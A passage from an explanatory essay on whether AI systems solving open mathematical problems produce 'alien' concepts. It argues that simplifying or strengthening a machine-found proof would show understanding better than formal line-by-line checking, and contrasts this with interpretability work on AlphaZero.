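*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* says alien concepts are most likely in mathematics, where AI systems began to solve important open problems in 2026. People can trust a proof without understanding why it works if it is written in a formal language, because a program can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. Similarly, a chess player can use a program to confirm that a move is best without seeing why.

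Suppose a model proves that computers can solve some well-known problem very slightly faster than researchers had assumed. The practical gain would be tiny, so the value of the result would depend on whether people could use ideas from the proof elsewhere. If experts managed to simplify the proof or strengthen its conclusion, that would be one sign that its ideas could be reused. Simplifying a proof requires knowing which parts matter, and strengthening it requires seeing how far the argument can go. Success at either would be much better evidence of understanding than checking every line.

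Such work would take the kind of effort Olah had in mind, but it differs from what Schut and colleagues attempted with AlphaZero. The experts would start from a written argument, in a language mathematicians developed to explain ideas to one another, and wouldn't need to look inside the model. The concepts that led the model to the argument might be quite different from the ones experts used to explain it. Mathematicians don't need the model's own concepts once the proof makes sense, but someone who wants to predict what the model will do next does need them.
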